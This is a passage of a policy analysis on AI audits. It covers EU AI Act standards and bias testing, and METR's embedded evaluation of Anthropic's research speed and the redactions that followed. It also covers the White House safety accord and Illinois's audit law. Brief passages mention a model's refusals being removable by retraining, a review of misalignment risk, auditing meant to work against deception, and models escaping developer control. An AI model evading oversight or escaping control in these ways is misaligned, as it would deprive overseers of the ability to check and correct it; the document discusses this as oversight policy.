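The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) puts at 10–15% of all AI. They include software for hiring, marking exams, scoring borrowers and assessing welfare claims, as well as AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, inform users and allow for human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. The provider must also run a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for meeting these duties.

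The Act states these requirements in general terms. For example, software that ranks job applicants must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure or test. A harmonised standard, a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, is supposed to supply the detail. It could specify what to measure, on which data, and how to record the result. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, which checks it against the legal requirements. If it passes, the provider signs a declaration, adds the CE mark, and can then sell the system throughout the EU.

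Harmonised standards are voluntary, but providers have a strong incentive to follow them. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, any provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the system breaks the law. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to justify its own methods.

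### Which systems need an outside certifier

Some conformity assessments involve a notified body, a certification organisation that a national authority has designated, but many do not. Article 43 sets out the rules, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it with the latest changes.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
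| Hiring, education, credit, welfare, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and courts | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, which is often a notified body |

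Most of the systems in the earlier cases would therefore need no outside auditor under the AI Act. New York requires an independent audit of hiring software, while in the EU the seller can assess the same software itself. A provider can also decide that a system in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. But it must document that decision and enter the system in an EU database, which is an improvement on New York, where an employer that decides the law doesn't apply leaves no record.

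Missing standards affect which companies need an outside certifier, as well as how companies show they comply. A company selling face recognition can assess its own system only if there is a full set of standards to apply. Some product laws also let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow standards. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these manufacturers can do so only if they have also applied standards or specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Late standards therefore push more companies towards outside certifiers, known as notified bodies, but member states have also been late in setting up the system for designating these bodies. As a stopgap, the regulation lets bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, provided they apply for designation under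 the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, to write the technical standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission issues a new request after CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
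| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announce a shortcut to speed up the work |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt the first requested standard, EN 18286, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk duties, enters into force |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal lists EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
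| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing by its research service, gives the second deadline as August 2025, but a presentation by CEN and CENELEC gives it as August 2026. Almost all of the standards missed both dates.

The standards are late partly because the European Commission asked for them to reflect "the generally acknowledged state of the art", which may not exist yet. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, says that some areas have no state of the art to write down. He also says that JTC 21 is unusually large and diverse, which slows consensus. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

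Draft standards normally go to a public consultation, called the Enquiry, and then to a formal vote of the national bodies. Under the October 2025 shortcut, CEN and CENELEC will publish without the vote if the Enquiry goes well and deal with comments in the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves time but weakens the consultation, because a standard may take effect before anyone corrects a serious flaw that a group has found.

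Article 41 also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The EU instead postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force six days before they were due to start. Its preamble gives the late standards as one of the main reasons. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the law on machinery.

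The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. EN 18286 went out for consultation in late 2025 and reached the Official Journal about a year later. At that pace, a draft that entered consultation in December 2026 would become fully usable just as the first duties begin, leaving providers no time to apply it. According to the Parliament's briefing, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard in October 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists standards on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias as still under development. CEN and CENELEC had meanwhile published a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, but it does not cover how to test a system.

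In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same complaint. A postponement does not settle what the tests should be. It also puts the people these systems judge at a lasting disadvantage. A company that lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can go on selling that model to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

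### Why experts cannot agree on a test for bias

Article 10 requires providers to look for bias in their data that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and to take appropriate steps against it, but it sets no limit on how much bias may remain. James Davenport, who leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for the data standard, outlined the section on bias in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. One planned heading was "Measures of bias (help welcomed)".

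A made-up example shows why help was needed. Two companies sell software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. A tester runs both products on 10,000 photographs, 200 of which show cancer.

| Cancers found | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| In light-skinned patients | 171 of 190 (90%) | 162 of 190 (85%) |
| In dark-skinned patients | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| In all patients | 177 of 200 (88.5%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

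Only A would meet a standard that required software to find 88% of all cancers, and only B would meet one that allowed a gap of at most ten percentage points between groups. The experts could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about which product is better, because A finds nine more cancers in one group and B finds two more in the other. Knowledge of statistics can't tell them how much overall accuracy to give up for equal treatment.

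They might not accept the figures either, because the test contains only ten dark-skinned patients with cancer, too few for a reliable rate. The tester could add hundreds of pictures of dark-skinned patients to get a more reliable rate, but the test data would then no longer resemble a typical clinic's patients. Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative", which could reasonably describe either set of pictures.

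The standard also has to work for very different products. Software that detects cancer can be checked against laboratory results, but there is no equivalent way to check whether an applicant rejected by hiring software would have been good at the job. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, warns that the standards bodies could end up with rules too vague to guide anyone or too rigid to suit the variety of systems and values. The Commission adds to the difficulty by asking, in its checklist, for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that other people can reproduce.

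A common way around such disagreements is to standardise the process. The provider might have to choose a measure of bias, explain the choice, test the system and record what it did about the results. This would be better than having no rules, because an inspector could see the choice and question it. But Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could "tick all the boxes" while the harm remained. The makers of A and B could each choose the measure that favours their own product, and under the presumption of conformity, an authority that objected would have to prove them wrong.

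### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

In the meantime, companies can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself, and correct problems. An outside certifier checks that these procedures exist and that staff follow them.

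The makers of A and B could both hold the certificate. A hospital would learn from it that someone at each company is responsible for looking into missed cancers, but not how many cancers the software misses.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds to the general international rules for certifying management systems, which already cover matters such as impartiality and complaints. The additions include what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. They should make it harder for a firm with no knowledge of AI to sell certificates after a quick look at the paperwork, but auditors will still be assessing the management system rather than the AI itself.

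A company cannot use its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to claim the presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The European Commission concluded that the standard was unsuitable for covering the Act's duty on quality management, because the two have different objectives and define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its own goals, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to other people's health, safety and rights. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects older applicants but never leads to a lawsuit might be a small risk under ISO's definition and a large one under the Act's.

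CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote EN 18286 specifically for the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance, but it too sets requirements for organisations that provide AI systems. So the one harmonised standard available in late 2026 can help show that a provider is well organised, but providers still have no agreed way to show that a system is accurate or fair.

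### Who writes the standards

If a standard has to settle how much bias is acceptable, it matters who writes it. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, searched for people who mentioned the work online, mostly on LinkedIn. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13, or 9%, from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

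The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different count, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. Neither count is very reliable. People who promote their work on LinkedIn may not be typical of the committee, and outsiders cannot check the questionnaire results because they are on a platform that requires a login. The counts may also differ partly because they treated self-employed consultants differently. A headcount also does not measure how much time each person can spend on the work.

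Large companies have an advantage in setting standards because taking part requires time and money. Experts join through a national standards body, which usually charges a membership fee, and then attend meetings for years. A multinational can join several national delegations. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who all voiced similar opinions and turned out to have "the same line manager". Companies that already have an internal policy on a topic such as testing for bias can also offer it as the first draft of a standard, and everyone else then has to argue for changes.

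The EU funds some groups that can oppose large technology companies in standard-setting. On average, it gives the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, though these grants cover their work on all standards, not just AI. The trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness, and an association of small businesses chairs the working group that produced EN 18286, so large technology companies do not control every part of the process. Still, people assessed by high-risk systems have even less of a voice in it than Amsterdam's welfare recipients had on Smart Check, because they can take part only through organisations with enough money and expertise.

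The Commission argues that the work needs technical knowledge from industry, and that the strict conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude the companies that build AI. That is a good reason to let companies take part but not to keep their names secret, because an expert can disclose an employer and stay on the committee. At present the Commission itself can see only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

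Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who decided the case on 25 November 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission does review the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, and suggested how. Because these are only suggestions and the standards bodies are private, the membership list may well remain secret while the committee finishes the remaining standards.

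### A standards board for AI audits

David Manheim and colleagues proposed a different arrangement in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024). They argue that publishing ever more separate standards can do harm, because the standards contradict each other, go out of date and are easy to ignore. They want a permanent board to develop audit methods and revise them as the technology changes. Aviation, nuclear power and financial accounting have lasting institutions of this kind, and Manheim and colleagues recommend copying how those fields govern their audits as well as the audits themselves.

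Brundage and colleagues make a similar proposal for auditors of the most capable AI models. Their example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. An AI equivalent would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit them, withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and fine those who seriously broke the rules. To find bad audits, it could have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access as the first, much like the re-checks in Gujarat.

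There are several reasons to doubt that a board would solve the problems JTC 21 has had:

- It would need the same scarce experts, many of whom work for AI companies or audit firms.
- Its members would disagree about products A and B just as JTC 21's members would.
- If it revised its rules every few months, companies could struggle to keep up, and results from different years would be hard to compare.
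- If it fixed its methods too early, it could discourage better ones.
- Countries might set up rival boards, which would recreate the contradictory standards that Manheim and colleagues want to avoid.

Lam and colleagues also leave open who should write audit standards, and note that the writers must choose between competing definitions of fairness. A board could choose by majority vote and publish its reasons, which would be quicker than waiting for consensus and more transparent than the present process. But the choice is political, so an elected body should probably set the limits on bias and let the board decide how to measure it.

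The case for a board is stronger for supervising auditors. The PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. It deliberately picks many risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. The figure could mean that two decades of supervision have not made audits reliable. But investors would not know about the problem without the inspections, and nobody can produce a comparable figure for AI audits.

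### When a certifier misses a fraud

Certifiers may also take more care if people harmed by a bad product can sue them. The best-known European test of this involves the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone but secretly filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone, until French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had approved PIP's quality system.

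TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It had not examined the implants themselves or the company's business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it too.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do. In Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland (2017), the EU court ruled that the law on medical devices at the time imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out.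 The court also held that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but that national law determined when patients could claim damages.

Schmitt lost when the case returned to Germany, because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had received such a warning. In 2020, however, the same German court ruled in a health insurer's case that a notified body can in principle owe damages to patients if it neglects its duties. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, the highest civil court reopened the case in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in 2021. A woman's chance of compensation therefore depended on where she sued, and she might wait more than ten years for the outcome.

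The EU has since tightened the law on medical devices, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits. The AI Act also gives them more power than TÜV Rheinland was required to use. They can demand the data a provider used to train and test a system, run their own tests if the provider's don't satisfy them, and in some cases examine the model. A court could reasonably expect a certifier with these powers to notice more than a certifier that only reviewed procedures. Notified bodies must also normally carry liability insurance.

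If product A missed a patient's cancer, the patient would still have to show that the certifier had done its job badly. In the PIP case, everyone agreed that industrial silicone did not belong in the implants. But until there is a standard for accuracy or bias, the certifier of product A can reply that no rule required the software to find more than 60% of cancers in dark-skinned patients. If a hiring system wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant will usually have no certifier to sue, because the Act lets the provider assess its own system.

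## Anthropic, METR and the White House accord: evaluators chosen by the developer

Under the EU's AI Act, an outside certifier can demand the data a provider used to train a system. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, sees only what their developers agree to show it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showed METR more than METR had expected, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic and five other companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the promise doesn't specify what the auditor will be allowed to see or publish.

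### Four kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues described the underlying problem in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access, so they could only send a model questions and read its answers. The paper argues that they also need white-box access to the internal numbers that determine how the model behaves, and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer trained, tested and deployed it. Interviews with staff can fill gaps in the developer's documents.

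Suppose a developer claims its model will not help anyone write a computer virus, and the model refuses all 1,000 requests for help that an auditor sends. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate for requests like these could still be about three in 1,000, so 3,000 out of a million might succeed. Attackers may also ask in ways the auditor never thought of.

| Access | What the auditor could learn about the claim |
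|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the model refuses the requests the auditor tries |
| Model internals | Whether a little extra training would remove the refusals and leave a model that can write viruses |
| Documents | Whether the developer had trained the model on the same requests |
| Staff interviews | Why the developer chose its own tests, and what worried the people who ran them |

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had. A favourable verdict from an auditor who saw only 1,000 refusals deserves less trust than the same verdict from one who also tried to retrain the model.

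### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

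METR was already working on the narrower question of how much faster Anthropic's research had become and how much of the change was due to AI. If AI models help build their successors, a company's technology could advance faster than outsiders can assess its risks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic, or about half a year of one person's time. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

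The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to use those models. METR had extensive access to documents and staff but had to take Anthropic's benchmark scores for the models on trust. This was reasonable for a study of research speed, because using a model does not show how quickly the company built it, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the model is safe.

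Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through the work it withdrew one planned check, in which METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The withdrawal shows that Anthropic could still narrow the scope after the work had begun. It does not show how the company divides its computing power, because METR had not yet reached any conclusion.

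### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but this accounted only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other analytical choices, such as its assumption about how difficult the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

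METR also repeated the calculation with models from all developers and got 1.4. It offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

A sceptic could argue from the benchmark figures alone that Anthropic had hardly sped up. METR reached its estimate of about two by weighing these figures with other evidence, some of it not public.

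METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the increase and everything else, such as hiring, 0.2. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. They conflict with the main estimate less than they appear to, because AI may speed up only part of a project. If an experiment takes five days to program and five days to run, making the programming 12 times faster cuts the total from ten days to about 5.4, which is less than a twofold speedup.

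### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR had reviewed Anthropic's account of this risk before. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion in a review published in May, but said that the report did not adequately support it.

The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants and questions that were too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if the report had been its only evidence. It changed its view because of other information, including its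 own tests of the model.

The August report raised a different problem because Anthropic wrote a public and a private version. In the public version, according to Brinsa, the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

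METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was literally true of that indicator, but few readers would have guessed how close the number was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

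Anthropic worded its answer cautiously because it believed its own estimate was probably too high. But it gave the public a firmer answer than it gave METR. Only someone who had read both versions could point out the difference, and an auditor who could only question Claude through a chat window would never have found it.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold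 confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review of another part of the August risk report, on misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was produced under older terms, which gave Anthropic more control over publication but led to no redactions.

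| METR's publication | What it used | Anthropic's rights | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | To veto publication or redact any part | None |
| Review of the automated research section, 5 November | The private risk report and extensive other data | To redact non-public information | METR described all those important to its conclusions |
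| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and staff interviews | To redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

The amount Anthropic removed is a poor basis for ranking these publications. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight, and evaluators who see less confidential information have less to reveal. A company could avoid redactions entirely by showing its evaluators only what it was willing to publish.

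Evaluators can sometimes publish without heavy redaction, though. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot examined a different risk, so its evidence may have been less useful to competitors.

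METR kept control of its methods and conclusions in the November assessment, so readers can rely on "about twice as fast" being what most of its evaluators believed after seeing the evidence. Readers also know roughly what kind of evidence was redacted, but they can't check whether METR weighed it well. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same documents might have settled on 1.3 times as fast. It also acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than METR would have liked.

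### Who should decide what stays secret

Anthropic has a serious argument for confidentiality. It says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those on computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because helping other laboratories go faster would work against the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged on the industry in September.

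The argument justifies keeping some evidence secret, but not necessarily letting Anthropic choose which evidence. Outside readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing fact, and the company benefits from both. METR passed on Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. In Anthropic's favour, the private report's less confident wording became public even though it made the company's public statement look worse.

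In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity, several weeks before the assessment came out. One of her arguments is that outside scientists should be able to form their own views instead of trusting an evaluator's judgement. If evaluators explain their evidence and methods, others can tell which of them are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

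Cotra also argues that competitors need to know how each company handles risks in enough detail to copy what works. This only partly conflicts with Anthropic's reason for the redactions, because the two sides are partly talking about different information. A description of how a company monitors its AI agents would mainly help competitors be safer, while an estimate of which algorithms had improved most might mainly help them be faster. The difficult cases are those that do both, such as a list of the bottlenecks that still slow research. Outsiders would want the list to judge how soon progress might speed up again, and rivals would want it for their own planning.

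A public body or an agreed outside expert could decide those cases by reading METR's full report and ruling on each disputed passage. A regulator has a similar role under the Digital Services Act when a platform cites trade secrets to withhold data from researchers. The referee would need good security and enough technical knowledge to distinguish a real secret from one the developer would merely prefer to hide, and few public bodies have both. But ruling on disputed passages would take much less work than repeating the whole assessment.

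### An evaluator that takes no fee

METR relies on donations and has a policy of disclosing any conflicts of interest it cannot avoid. It took no money from Anthropic for the assessment but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. In Gujarat, auditors who were neither chosen nor paid by the plants they inspected reported more honestly. Under METR's arrangement, Anthropic does not pay the evaluator but still chooses it.

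An evaluator can also depend on a developer for access. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies let it in again. For an organisation that exists to evaluate the most capable models, losing access to one of the few companies that make them could hurt more than losing a fee. METR also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

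In a widely shared proposal, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that its people are too close to Anthropic's, and that the company can take away any authority METR has. On the second point, Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

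What METR published after the essay appeared in September weakens part of the essay's argument. METR suggested a more informative wording for Anthropic's public claim and drew attention to the company's redactions, which evaluators unwilling to upset Anthropic would hardly have done. But the dropped check on computing power supports the point about authority, since a bank can't tell its supervisor to stop looking at the loans halfway through an inspection.

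Anthropic defines independence to mean that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. A consultancy sells many other services, so its independence depends on whether it may also sell them to the developer. The Digital Services Act restricts such sales by auditors of large platforms.

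Cotra doubts that anyone is ready to audit the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that developers' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and that scientists have no settled way to measure it. She concludes that outside groups should investigate open questions, as METR did when it asked how fast Anthropic's research was moving. METR would probably carry out some of those investigations, so its staff have an interest in the idea. But the dispute over "a factor of 2" supports her, because Anthropic made an unusually precise claim and METR still could not say for certain whether it was true.

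### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside testers of leading models already do. The auditor's findings assume that the company has been basically honest. The next two levels add time, internal evidence and independent checks, so the conclusion depends less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors would monitor a company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tried to deceive them. Governments could then rely on the results to judge whether another country was keeping to an AI agreement.

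The first level is feasible now, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second level soon. The higher levels will need new technology, such as reliable ways to verify what a company's computers are doing without exposing its secrets.

METR's assessment is hard to assign to a single level. Private reports and staff interviews go well beyond ordinary outside testing, but METR examined only one question at one company and could not rerun the benchmarks on unreleased models. If someone at Anthropic had invented the scores, METR might not have noticed. There is no sign that anyone did, but readers need to know which kinds of dishonesty an audit could have detected, and they could learn this from a published level.

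The repeat audits that Brundage and colleagues suggest for catching bad auditors would also help with redactions. A second team, which someone other than Anthropic would have to choose, could read everything METR read and publish only its own estimate. If that estimate was also about two, the public would have good reason to trust METR without seeing the confidential charts, whereas an estimate of 1.2 would show that the answer depended heavily on who made the judgment.

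### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed the dates in early December with the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company now has to do:

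| By | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet as a committee and check whether the company is complying |

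A company that misses one of these dates breaks a promise but does not break the law. Even a company that meets them all may tell the public little. It could sign a contract on 31 December with a firm that starts work the following summer, examines a single model and reports privately to the board. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The published commitments also leave open who counts as an auditor. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", so it may regard METR as sufficient, but METR has said in the past that it did not claim to have audited anything. If evaluators count, Anthropic has already met the deadline. But if an auditor must give formal assurance against agreed criteria, it may be impossible for any of the six to meet the deadline properly, because nobody has agreed on the criteria.

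The auditor's independence is just as uncertain. The list of deadlines includes no rules on whether an auditor may sell the company other services, own its shares or take a job there the following month. It also leaves open whether the auditor can see unreleased models, whether the company can end a line of inquiry, and who decides on redactions. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that these last three questions will come up within weeks.

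Fixing a date first and working out the details later has some merit. The EU waited for its technical standards instead, and had to postpone most of its rules for high-risk systems by more than a year. Companies that hire auditors now will at least learn what access auditors need and which of their own claims nobody can check. The danger is that the first contracts become the model for later ones. Auditors under the Digital Services Act also started without clear criteria, and many ended up using the platforms' own.

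The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would guarantee a market for firms that sell audits, so they have a commercial reason to call the voluntary version inadequate. They may well be right, but a law that only required each company to hire an auditor would benefit those firms without better informing the public. For everyone else, the most important details are who picks the auditor, what it may examine and who controls the published report. Illinois has already passed a law requiring audits of the largest developers.

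## Illinois and California: a compulsory audit and a register of auditors

Six companies have promised under the White House accord to hire an auditor, but a company that changes its mind breaks no law. Illinois has made a yearly audit compulsory through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it goes further than the frontier AI laws of California and New York, which do not require an independent audit. Two months later, California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires anyone to hire one.

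### Who has to be audited in Illinois

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

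The Act deals mainly with catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A hiring model that unfairly rejected 100,000 people would fall outside this definition, so the audits would not help most of the people in the earlier cases.

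From 2028, each large developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards against them, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company.

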